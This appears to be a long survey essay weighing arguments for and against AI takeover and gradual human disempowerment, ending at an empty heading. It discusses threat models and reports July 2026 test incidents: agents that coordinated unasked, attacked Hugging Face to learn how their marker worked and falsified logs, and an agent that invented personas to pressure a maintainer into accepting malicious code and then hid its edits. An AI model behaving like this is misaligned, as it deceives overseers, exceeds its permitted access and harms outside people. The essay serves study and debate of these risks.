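Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, asks readers to suppose, odd as it sounds, that people keep building AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would do this and asks only whether they could literally kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone. He thinks they could, because there would be so many of them.

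His estimate of how many rests on the gap between the cost of creating an AI system and the cost of running it. Developers create a system by training it, which takes a huge amount of computing once. Running the finished system takes far less. So whoever trains the first human-level system already has enough computers to run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the training budget would pay for

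10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ copies,

or about 320 million, each running for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run lasted three months instead of a year, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once.

The running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and the training budget is about ten times what the report projects will be available in 2036, roughly when Karnofsky supposes the system arrives. Each of these choices makes the answer ten times larger.

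| Operations used in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁵ (central) | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ (central for 2036) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ (central for 2036) | 10¹⁵ (central) | 3.2 million |

The number of copies in the last row is too low, because a developer with so small a budget would probably not have a human-level system. On the report's central assumptions, training such a system takes much more computing and happens later, which Karnofsky notes would make the number of copies higher than his estimate. Even 3.2 million copies would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

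Later figures vary widely. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, has 100 million copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed (quoted in Buterin 2025, *My response to AI 2027*). That would equal 240 billion people thinking at the normal rate, about 750 times Karnofsky's number. In an actual experiment in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026). This is thousands of times below Karnofsky's figure, but it does not show how many agents the company could have run.

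Karnofsky expects people to give a large population of AI programs most of its power, because AI is profitable. Companies would run more copies, give them a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps let them operate vehicles, robots and weapons. If each copy could earn as much as a well-paid engineer or trader, their combined economy might rival the human one. People could still switch off the servers, so the systems would need premises of their own. They could get these through human allies, whom they might deceive, threaten, pay, or win over with honest offers, such as good treatment later in return for help now. The authorities would find it hard to identify a base that legally belonged to a person. Once the base was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

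Running fewer copies would not necessarily be safer, because it could leave many computers unused, and a single system that escaped human control could copy itself onto them with little competition. Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase Karnofsky borrows.

Karnofsky argues that rivalry between AI owners does not help prevent a takeover if the systems side with one another against their owners. This rivalry is the usual reason for optimism, since no company or government would want another's system to win. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

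The strongest part of this case is the arithmetic, and the weakest is the claim that the AI copies would act together. Karnofsky assumes this coordination and says little about how it would arise, beyond noting that AI systems could, for instance, email one another. Three hundred million people with internet connections could not overthrow the world's governments unless they agreed to try, trusted one another and kept quiet about it, whereas small, well-organised groups have often ruled much larger populations. The systems would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running, which for now takes a great many people.

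### How training could favour systems that seek influence

Karnofsky also sets aside the question of where hostile aims would come from. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that they could arise without anyone intending them. Training amounts to a search through many ways of behaving, in which developers keep whatever scores well. If the search finds a system that wants influence and understands its situation, that system will also score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. The trainers may be unable to distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the job, since the two may behave identically for years until the first has an opportunity to take power.

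Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He worries mainly because influence is useful for a great many goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He is reassured mainly by the fact that training works by small changes, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to benefit from scheming. But if it still understands its goal imperfectly when it becomes sophisticated, a slightly stronger drive for influence could raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal would. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

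AI systems with aims of their own would be difficult to get rid of. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Human inspectors have to outthink the systems, and once they cannot, they will need AI inspectors, which come out of the same kind of training. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people who deploy AI systems today often have to understand the job quite well, but AI is likely to take over deploying them too. The world then becomes harder for people to follow even if no system is hiding anything.

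At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful. They would make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company ran off with the money. Christiano argues that if people were good at catching small failures, they might never experience a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive remedy.

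The danger begins when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Until then, a system that seeks influence does best by behaving well, but afterwards it may do better by securing a place in whatever follows a collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse, with each failing system disrupting others and frightened people making matters worse. Humans could also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might one day issue an order, find it ignored, and then discover that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

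One objection to the version with a collapse is that systems with a lot of influence would have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another to prevent one. This objection is weaker against the quiet version because the systems keep everything running. Bales's doubts apply to both versions, however. Wanting influence over the next task, or within one company, is very different from having a plan for the whole world, and Christiano's argument about scores does not establish how far ahead a trained system would look.

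### Handing over control because it pays

The AI systems Christiano describes gain their positions by being useful. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (March 14, 2025) focuses on this step, in which people hand over the economy and critical infrastructure "willingly and enthusiastically". It appeared in a series whose writers speak for themselves rather than for the institute.

This view draws its evidence from what developers and businesses have already done. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly companies would seal off an advanced system, and some assumed nobody would connect one to the open internet. In practice, companies routinely let their models write and run code, often with only token supervision, and customers rushed to connect the models to every tool and database they had. They did this because it worked. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory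 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Improvements like that soon become standard, and going without them starts to look wasteful. AI also makes it cheaper to change suppliers, because it can convert old data and software to suit a new system, so businesses can keep moving to whichever system is best.

MIRI's essay argues that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy by the time anyone had reason to fear it, because it would be the most capable system around and people connect the most capable system to everything. The essay adds that people would be unlikely to agree to switch it off in time.

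To explain why careful owners might not keep a closer watch on their AI systems, the essay imagines two investment firms with equally powerful AI systems that recommend trades. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation, asks the AI to explain it and runs tests where the explanation is unclear. The other does whatever its AI recommends and makes far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

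The example assumes that the AI already reliably beats human traders, as the essay openly states. It also depends on checking being slow and on the firm being able to afford the mistakes that checkers would catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unchecked AI had a one in five chance each year of making a ruinous trade that a checking team would have stopped. Only about one in nine unchecked firms would survive for ten years, and many investors would prefer the cautious firm. Competition might still favour recklessness, because the few survivors would be very rich and others would want to copy them.

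Trading is also an unusually favorable example for the argument, because a trader learns within days whether a recommendation made money. A government that follows an AI's advice on schools may wait ten years to learn whether it worked, and may never be sure. When results are slow and disputed, a rival who doesn't check the AI's advice has less of a visible advantage, and an official has less excuse for not checking it.

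Handing every decision to AI systems would lead to a takeover only if the systems had aims of their own. A firm that blindly follows good advice from a system that shares its aims just makes more money. MIRI's essay deliberately leaves out how AI systems would come to have aims of their own, so it depends on an argument such as Christiano's to explain that. It adds that a system with such aims would not need the secret sites Karnofsky describes, because it would already be inside the businesses and public services that mattered.

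### Would defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a well-known objection to the takeover story in *AI 2027*. In that scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends a few months building factories and solar farms around people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than this, but he mostly sets the timetable aside. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they were, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters to protect people from biological weapons.

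He considers biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and calls each "far from a slam-dunk" for the attacker. Against disease, he estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt detection and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but knowing that an attack might well partly fail could deter an AI that was already powerful and had something to lose.

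Buterin concedes that an attacker who alone had a superhuman tool for finding software flaws would find plenty. He argues that once everyone has such tools, developers can find and fix flaws before release, though he acknowledges that many computer security experts are less optimistic. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what other systems tell them, so that nobody faces a brilliant persuader alone. Reaching everyone in time would be hard, but it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and company staff who make the crucial decisions.

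These defences support one another, so they could fail together. If Consensus-1 controlled the local police, could disable every country's defences at once, or could convince people that defending themselves was unnecessary, the air filters would make little difference.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the bodyguard on each person's device would not exist. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that the defensive technology would come from AI systems, the best of which would be on the attacker's side. Those systems could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems by similar methods on similar data, and the systems might all have the same fault.

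Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggested checking for such sabotage by asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, people would have grounds for suspicion and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He was sure that if outside experts listed the top ten measures OpenAI ought to take against excessive concentration of power, the list would not match what the company was already doing, and he did not think this would force the company to change. An AI could likewise fund many worthwhile defensive projects but neglect the few that mattered most, and people might still argue about whether that proved anything.

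Kokotajlo also feared that trustworthy AI would lose if it was even six months behind, but Davidson thought six months was tolerable because building factories and weapons takes years. Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned systems would probably join forces and share what they gained. Another reader replied that one of them might prefer a deal with humanity for, say, 80% of the future's resources. But people could not enforce such a deal against a far more capable partner.

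Buterin shows that even an AI far cleverer than people would not be certain to take over. *AI 2027* does not establish that defences would fail to improve, and Kokotajlo expects that reality would be messier than the scenario. The deterrence argument is also reasonable, at least for an AI that weighs its chances. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise assumes that a rational system would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. But defence and deterrence both require at least one strong AI system that really works for the defenders. For that reason Buterin worries about any plan to build a single dominant AI and trust it, and Kokotajlo agrees. Whether rival systems would share a fault, or cooperate if they did, is partly an empirical question.

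### What AI agents did unasked in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a difficult test of hacking skill on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to communicate or to attack the company, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

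Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted a passing score. The agents could already produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated marker would also check their methods. So they set out to deceive the marker, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the marker worked.

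The way the agents organised themselves is more striking than their motive. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that started the message board was running short of computing, so it passed its work to a better-supplied successor, which then assigned jobs across the group. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents joined experiments that risked their own task so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale. At least one agent refused to join in because it judged the activity malicious, according to the version of the investigation posted on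 LessWrong.

The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the material, and they say the AI was often unreliable. They studied only about a week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but the investigators say that, apart from the omissions they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions. One LessWrong reader objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry.

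Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It was giving agents hacking challenges on simulated networks, with access to the real internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

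AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden it to. Some instructions also contained errors that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. The agent's beliefs are hard to establish. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, yet seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test. In its report, AISI describes its own analysis of the agent's beliefs as mixed and unfinished.

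The AISI figures bear on Demski's worry about a common fault. Models from two rival companies showed the same kind of misconduct, but at very different rates. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs. The difference in rates gives some support to Buterin's hope of a trustworthy defender. There is also a little evidence of the cooperation Karnofsky assumed. One agent in the AISI test left public messages and working accounts for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The agents in the OpenAI case ran on several different models, though all from one company.

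Conduct this serious still seems rare. Anthropic found four other incidents, all in hacking tests built by one partner, in which a setup error had connected Claude to the internet after the testers had told it there was no connection. In a wide search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe. All these cases also come from tests in which the assigned job was to break into something, and an agent doing somebody's accounts has less occasion to start hacking.

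None of the agents is known to have sought power over people. They were trying to finish a task or get a good mark, so the incidents are weak evidence for Christiano's influence-seeking systems. But the incidents do weaken Bales's reassurance that a system with a small, short-term goal has little reason to seize anything. The prospect of a passing score was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack an unrelated company.

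Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used and who was one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could recruit newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of how its next models are developed, and by then governments and armies might depend on them.

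Every step after the first in this account is ordinary. But the account depends on agents caring about the group's future for longer than a test lasts, and a reader of Cotra's post wondered whether the agents were instead just trying very hard to complete their tasks. In July, most of the activity died away when the agents' runs ended, but some of their projects had already outlasted the agents that began them.

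## The view that society would resist and adapt

In Cotra's account, companies and governments go on handing work to AI after an attack that made headlines. Some sceptics find this hard to believe, because people who stand to lose their jobs or independence to a new technology have often resisted it, and sometimes changed how it was developed or used. Others put more weight on inertia, and expect hospitals, courts and ministries to adopt AI slowly and keep ways of stopping it.

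### Conflict, backlash and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. Automation might, for instance, weaken unions and so make further automation easier, but it might also anger voters, who then elect a government that taxes it. The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues mention that societies learned to resist spam, and they propose remedies. But feedback that slows the process plays little part in their scenario.

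Jedlička blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual slide.

Society's response to AI will depend partly on what people think AI is doing. Even a sound bank can fail if its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, when a company cuts staff, Jedlička thinks whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI caused the cuts. Such beliefs could produce a backlash well before AI has replaced many workers. They could also speed up automation, because a company that believes its rivals are about to automate will hurry to automate too.

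Beliefs matter most when people organise around them. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and strikes by creative unions for rules on AI. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

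The machine-breakers are a weak precedent for successful resistance, because Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Screenwriters could win rules on AI in 2023 because studios still needed them to write scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers will lose that bargaining power as AI improves, so a revolt would have to come early. They also assume that automated police and surveillance would suppress a later one. Jedlička objects that they discuss this possibility only in passing, but he gives no reason to think such a revolt would succeed.

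Early decisions can also constrain later ones, an effect social scientists call path dependence. British railway companies built their tracks to different widths until the Gauge Act of 1846 set a standard. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty. Choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run or keep them on their own servers, could have equally lasting effects. Good rules adopted now might therefore last, but bad ones might too. The American example is also a reason for concern, because a war hastened the spread of a single system.

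Countries also differ in how they might respond to AI. Jedlička thinks the European Union's job protection and social security may help it absorb the shock of lost work, while China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what people read about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be global. This is a good objection to any scenario in which all countries change in the same way, and Shulman's example of Japan allowed for it. But differences between countries offer less protection if the cautious ones fall behind militarily, and generous social security brings back the problem of dependence on the state.

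The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may defend it. Others may show reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Jedlička expects both responses and thinks they could contribute to political conflict between the two groups. Reactance depends on noticing the threat, so an assistant that gives welcome advice may not provoke it the way one that gives orders might.

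All this leads to what Jedlička calls the social singularity. A technological singularity usually means a point at which AI begins to advance so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that point. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not qualify. For example, if mass strikes led several governments to close the largest data centres years before anyone had built the system the strikers feared, the prediction of a singularity would have helped to prevent it.

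Jedlička does not claim that the outcome would be good. Governments might suppress an uprising and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or set a society's path permanently. The world might also follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He warns against survivorship bias, judging a danger only by the cases people survived, and says that his arguments do not rule out a takeover attempt. So he gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but it could still happen.

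Conflict could even speed up delegation to AI. In Jedlička's own history of weapons, armies went from muzzle-loading guns to weapons of mass destruction in roughly a century, and the success of the atomic bomb project brought a lot of money into military science. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to speed up its decisions by letting AI make them. If it also fears its own citizens, it has a reason to prefer AI soldiers and clerks that cannot refuse an order. Whether unrest slows delegation probably depends on who wins, and the side with more AI may have the advantage.

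### Slow adoption and the boldest users

The best-known sceptical view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out their case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the world as those did, but over decades and with people and organisations mostly in control, and their argument does not rely on a revolt. They offer that forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could accept it and still think the chance of disaster uncomfortably high.

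They divide progress into stages. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gave large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product built on it. Early users then make simple apps with the product, and much later society adapts to it. Different factors limit how fast each stage can go. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. They argue that improving an AI system doesn't remove limits like these, because the limits lie outside it.

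For evidence, they looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit another crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital system tried a more ambitious tool for predicting sepsis and found that it missed two thirds of the cases.

Replying for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that these examples show how the most cautious institutions behave, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors can use a chatbot without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

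Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that surveys of doctors' AI use include tasks such as typing up dictated notes. In one survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. These numbers are now old, and 12% and 76% are too far apart to be measures of the same kind of use.

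Hours of use may be the wrong measure of AI's influence. When the US government announced new tariffs in 2025, several news outlets noticed that the odd formula behind them matched what four popular chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied using AI, but as Alexander remarks, one session with a chatbot would have been enough to influence world trade.

Companies that use AI boldly can come to dominate an industry even if cautious companies never change. As an invented example, suppose bold companies make up a tenth of an industry and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The bold companies would make up half the industry after about 16 years. If they doubled in size every year, they would need less than four. So Alexander's objection is right that bold users end up setting the pace, but change is rapid only where AI gives them a very large advantage.

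The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies use their own models as soon as the models work, and they face much less restraint in testing them than doctors, who are subject to malpractice suits and professional rules. The Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI developers in mid-2025.

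Slow change would not by itself remove the worry about gradual disempowerment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything caused by earlier technologies. If people lost their influence over 40 years instead of four, they would have more time to notice and object, but also more time to get used to the loss.

### Control points and the meaning of power

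Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, using methods such as auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. In their guide, they also argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to Narayanan's expectation that AI could take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, who long ran Apple. After the Industrial Revolution, machines supplied the muscle and people supplied the thinking, and the critique asks what would be left for people once machines did the thinking as well. A good auditor can keep control of decisions made by others, as a company's board does. But the auditor has to understand enough to object and be able to accept the delay that checking causes. In MIRI's story of the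 two investment firms, the outcome depended on the disadvantage of that delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people get this power mainly from their tools, and that AI adds to those tools, so it can make people more capable as it improves. They use this distinction between intelligence and power to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

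Alexander responds by citing a satirical paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person, since size is hard to define and a long, thin snake is difficult to rank. Yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence cannot be compared at all, but it doesn't address the point about power.

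Sceptics are right that power differs from intelligence, but this helps their case less than they suppose. A system could gain a great deal of power without being especially clever, because people gave it passwords, budgets and the authority to act. Most simple routes work this way. The distinction does count against stories in which a brilliant system takes over merely by thinking.

### What civilisation has survived

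Karnofsky shares some of the sceptics' doubts, although he takes the risk of AI takeover very seriously. On Cold Takes he calls mass unemployment and AI propaganda real concerns, but writes that if they were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. He thinks civilisation is "pretty robust", since in little more than a century it has come through world wars and dramatic changes in communication, lifestyles and values without seeming to come very close to collapse. He adds that the troubles people prepare for often never arrive, or arrive in a different form.

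The historical record supports this view. Newspapers, radio and television each gave propagandists a new tool, and whole trades have disappeared, yet humans have remained in control. Anyone who expects unemployment alone to end human control needs to explain what would be different this time.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments and employers still needed people through all of this, and the world wars even increased the need. Karnofsky is also writing about collapse and about which problems deserve his time, and a society could avoid collapse without staying under human control. For example, an economy could come through a crisis very well because AI systems were running it.

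### What happened to these claims in 2026

The incidents of July 2026 count against a central idea in the guide to AI as normal technology, that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. On this view, society has many chances to intervene because AI takes a long time to get from the laboratory to the market. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and came mostly from an unreleased prototype, so no customer or regulator had a chance to intervene.

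The incidents at OpenAI and AISI also weaken the claim that control is not particularly hard. Neither organization kept its agents within bounds, even though testing models is AISI's job. However, setup errors contributed to both incidents, and ordinary human review stopped the malicious code in AISI's. Such controls can clearly work, but the developers of these systems were worse at them than the guide suggests.

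In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument from slow adoption covers jobs but not misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. An AI agent that attacks on its own initiative can skip it too. Against misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They think this would work better than trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation, since rivals can match the leading models within months.

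Their position on AI that improves AI has shifted too. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. They admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026) gave that qualification more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July. He said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself, and that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. By November the philosopher Dan Williams accepted that AI is heading towards self-improvement and superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are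 Directionally Correct*, separates that claim from claims about how fast and how far AI will advance, where he leaves sceptics much more room to disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs has held up better. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) rejects their optimism about safety but agrees with them about work. In May, US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. More capable models do not refute the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor always expected capabilities to advance faster than their effects. But the figures cannot rule out a later fall in employment or pay, and in the simple model used by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise before they collapse.

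Predictions about society have a poor record on every side. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged. They admit that AI companions and the delusions some users developed surprised most observers, while the widely expected manipulation of elections had not happened by late 2025. This record is an equally good reason to distrust detailed stories of decline and confident forecasts that institutions will cope.

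Jedlička's complaint about passive societies looks stronger now that AI is clearly meeting opposition. Polls and local votes show that the public is uneasy, and in July Narayanan warned of a fiercer political backlash than the one already under way. So far the opposition has not amounted to a social singularity, since AI companies are still building larger systems.

### Four questions that divide the three views

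Much of the remaining disagreement is over factual questions about people and institutions. The first is whether people could still win concessions through property, votes and law if employers and governments no longer needed most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect these means of influence to weaken as the need for labour falls, while many sceptics think they would survive.

AI's ability to persuade is just as disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot changed opinions or raised money for charity would not settle this, because a person can donate without acting against their own interests. The relevant question for disempowerment is whether AI advice can steer decisions on a large scale while the people taking it still believe they are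 in charge.

The MIRI essay and Part II of Christiano's post assume that AI systems running power grids, payment systems and supply chains have power over the people who rely on them, once stopping the AI would be too disruptive. Sceptics reply that owners keep the passwords and can bring in auditors or a different supplier.

The fourth question, whether a loss of influence could be reversed, affects the other three. Even a large loss would be temporary if people noticed it and took back control. They would have to do so while they could still use strikes, elections or loyal soldiers.

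## Whether losing economic roles means losing power

Leverage, income and ownership are easy to confuse because most people get all three from a job. The job pays wages, the wages buy a house or a pension, and the employer has a reason to listen because workers could strike. But the three don't always go together. A nurse on strike has leverage because her hospital cannot run without nurses, even if she earns little and owns nothing. A retired nurse with a good pension has an income but no work to withhold. A landlord who owns three flats collects rent whether or not he works.

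AI could take away the leverage people get from working without making them poorer. People might lose their wages but receive more from the government than they ever earned, which would leave them richer but with less leverage. Or they might lose their jobs but keep shares in the companies that replaced them. Whether automation disempowers people therefore depends less on how much money they have than on whether votes and property rights still protect them once nobody needs their work.

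### A state budget before and after automation

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, mostly from workers. AI then takes over most jobs, the economy grows and revenue doubles, but nearly all of that revenue now comes from companies that run AI systems.

| Source of revenue ($ billion a year) | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on pay and on what workers buy | 80 | 20 |
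| Taxes on company profits | 12 | 170 |
| Other | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** |

The profit taxes in the first column are realistic. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The figure comes from The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on what happens to people when AI replaces their labour.

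Suppose half the workforce stops working and spending for a month. Before automation, the government loses $3.3 billion of that month's $8.3 billion in revenue, or 40%, and may soon struggle to pay the police. After automation, it loses 5%. If a company that pays a quarter of all profit taxes threatens to move abroad, it puts 3% of revenue at risk before automation and 21% after. The government once had to bargain with the strikers and could ignore the company. After automation, it has much more reason to bargain with the company.

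Nobody in this example has to be poorer, because the government has an extra $100 billion and could give it all away. But it has less to gain from spending money on people. Before automation, $1 billion spent on schools might have raised the pupils' lifetime earnings by $5 billion, and a 40% tax rate would have returned $2 billion to the treasury. If automation cuts the extra earnings to $0.5 billion, the treasury gets back $0.2 billion. Drago and Laine use this point against the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. They agree, but ask who would have a reason to fund the schools.

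*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for generous benefits, but it would also speed up the change shown in the table, because the government would need less revenue from workers.

The example leaves out votes. In a working democracy, a government that loses an election has to leave office no matter who paid the taxes, so people could have much more influence than the 5% suggests. Drago and Laine count elections and the threat of revolt, alongside money, among the reasons powerful organisations look after people. The budget shows only how people's taxes could stop mattering. The history of countries that live on oil is the nearest thing to a test of whether people keep political influence when that happens.

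### Evidence from oil states

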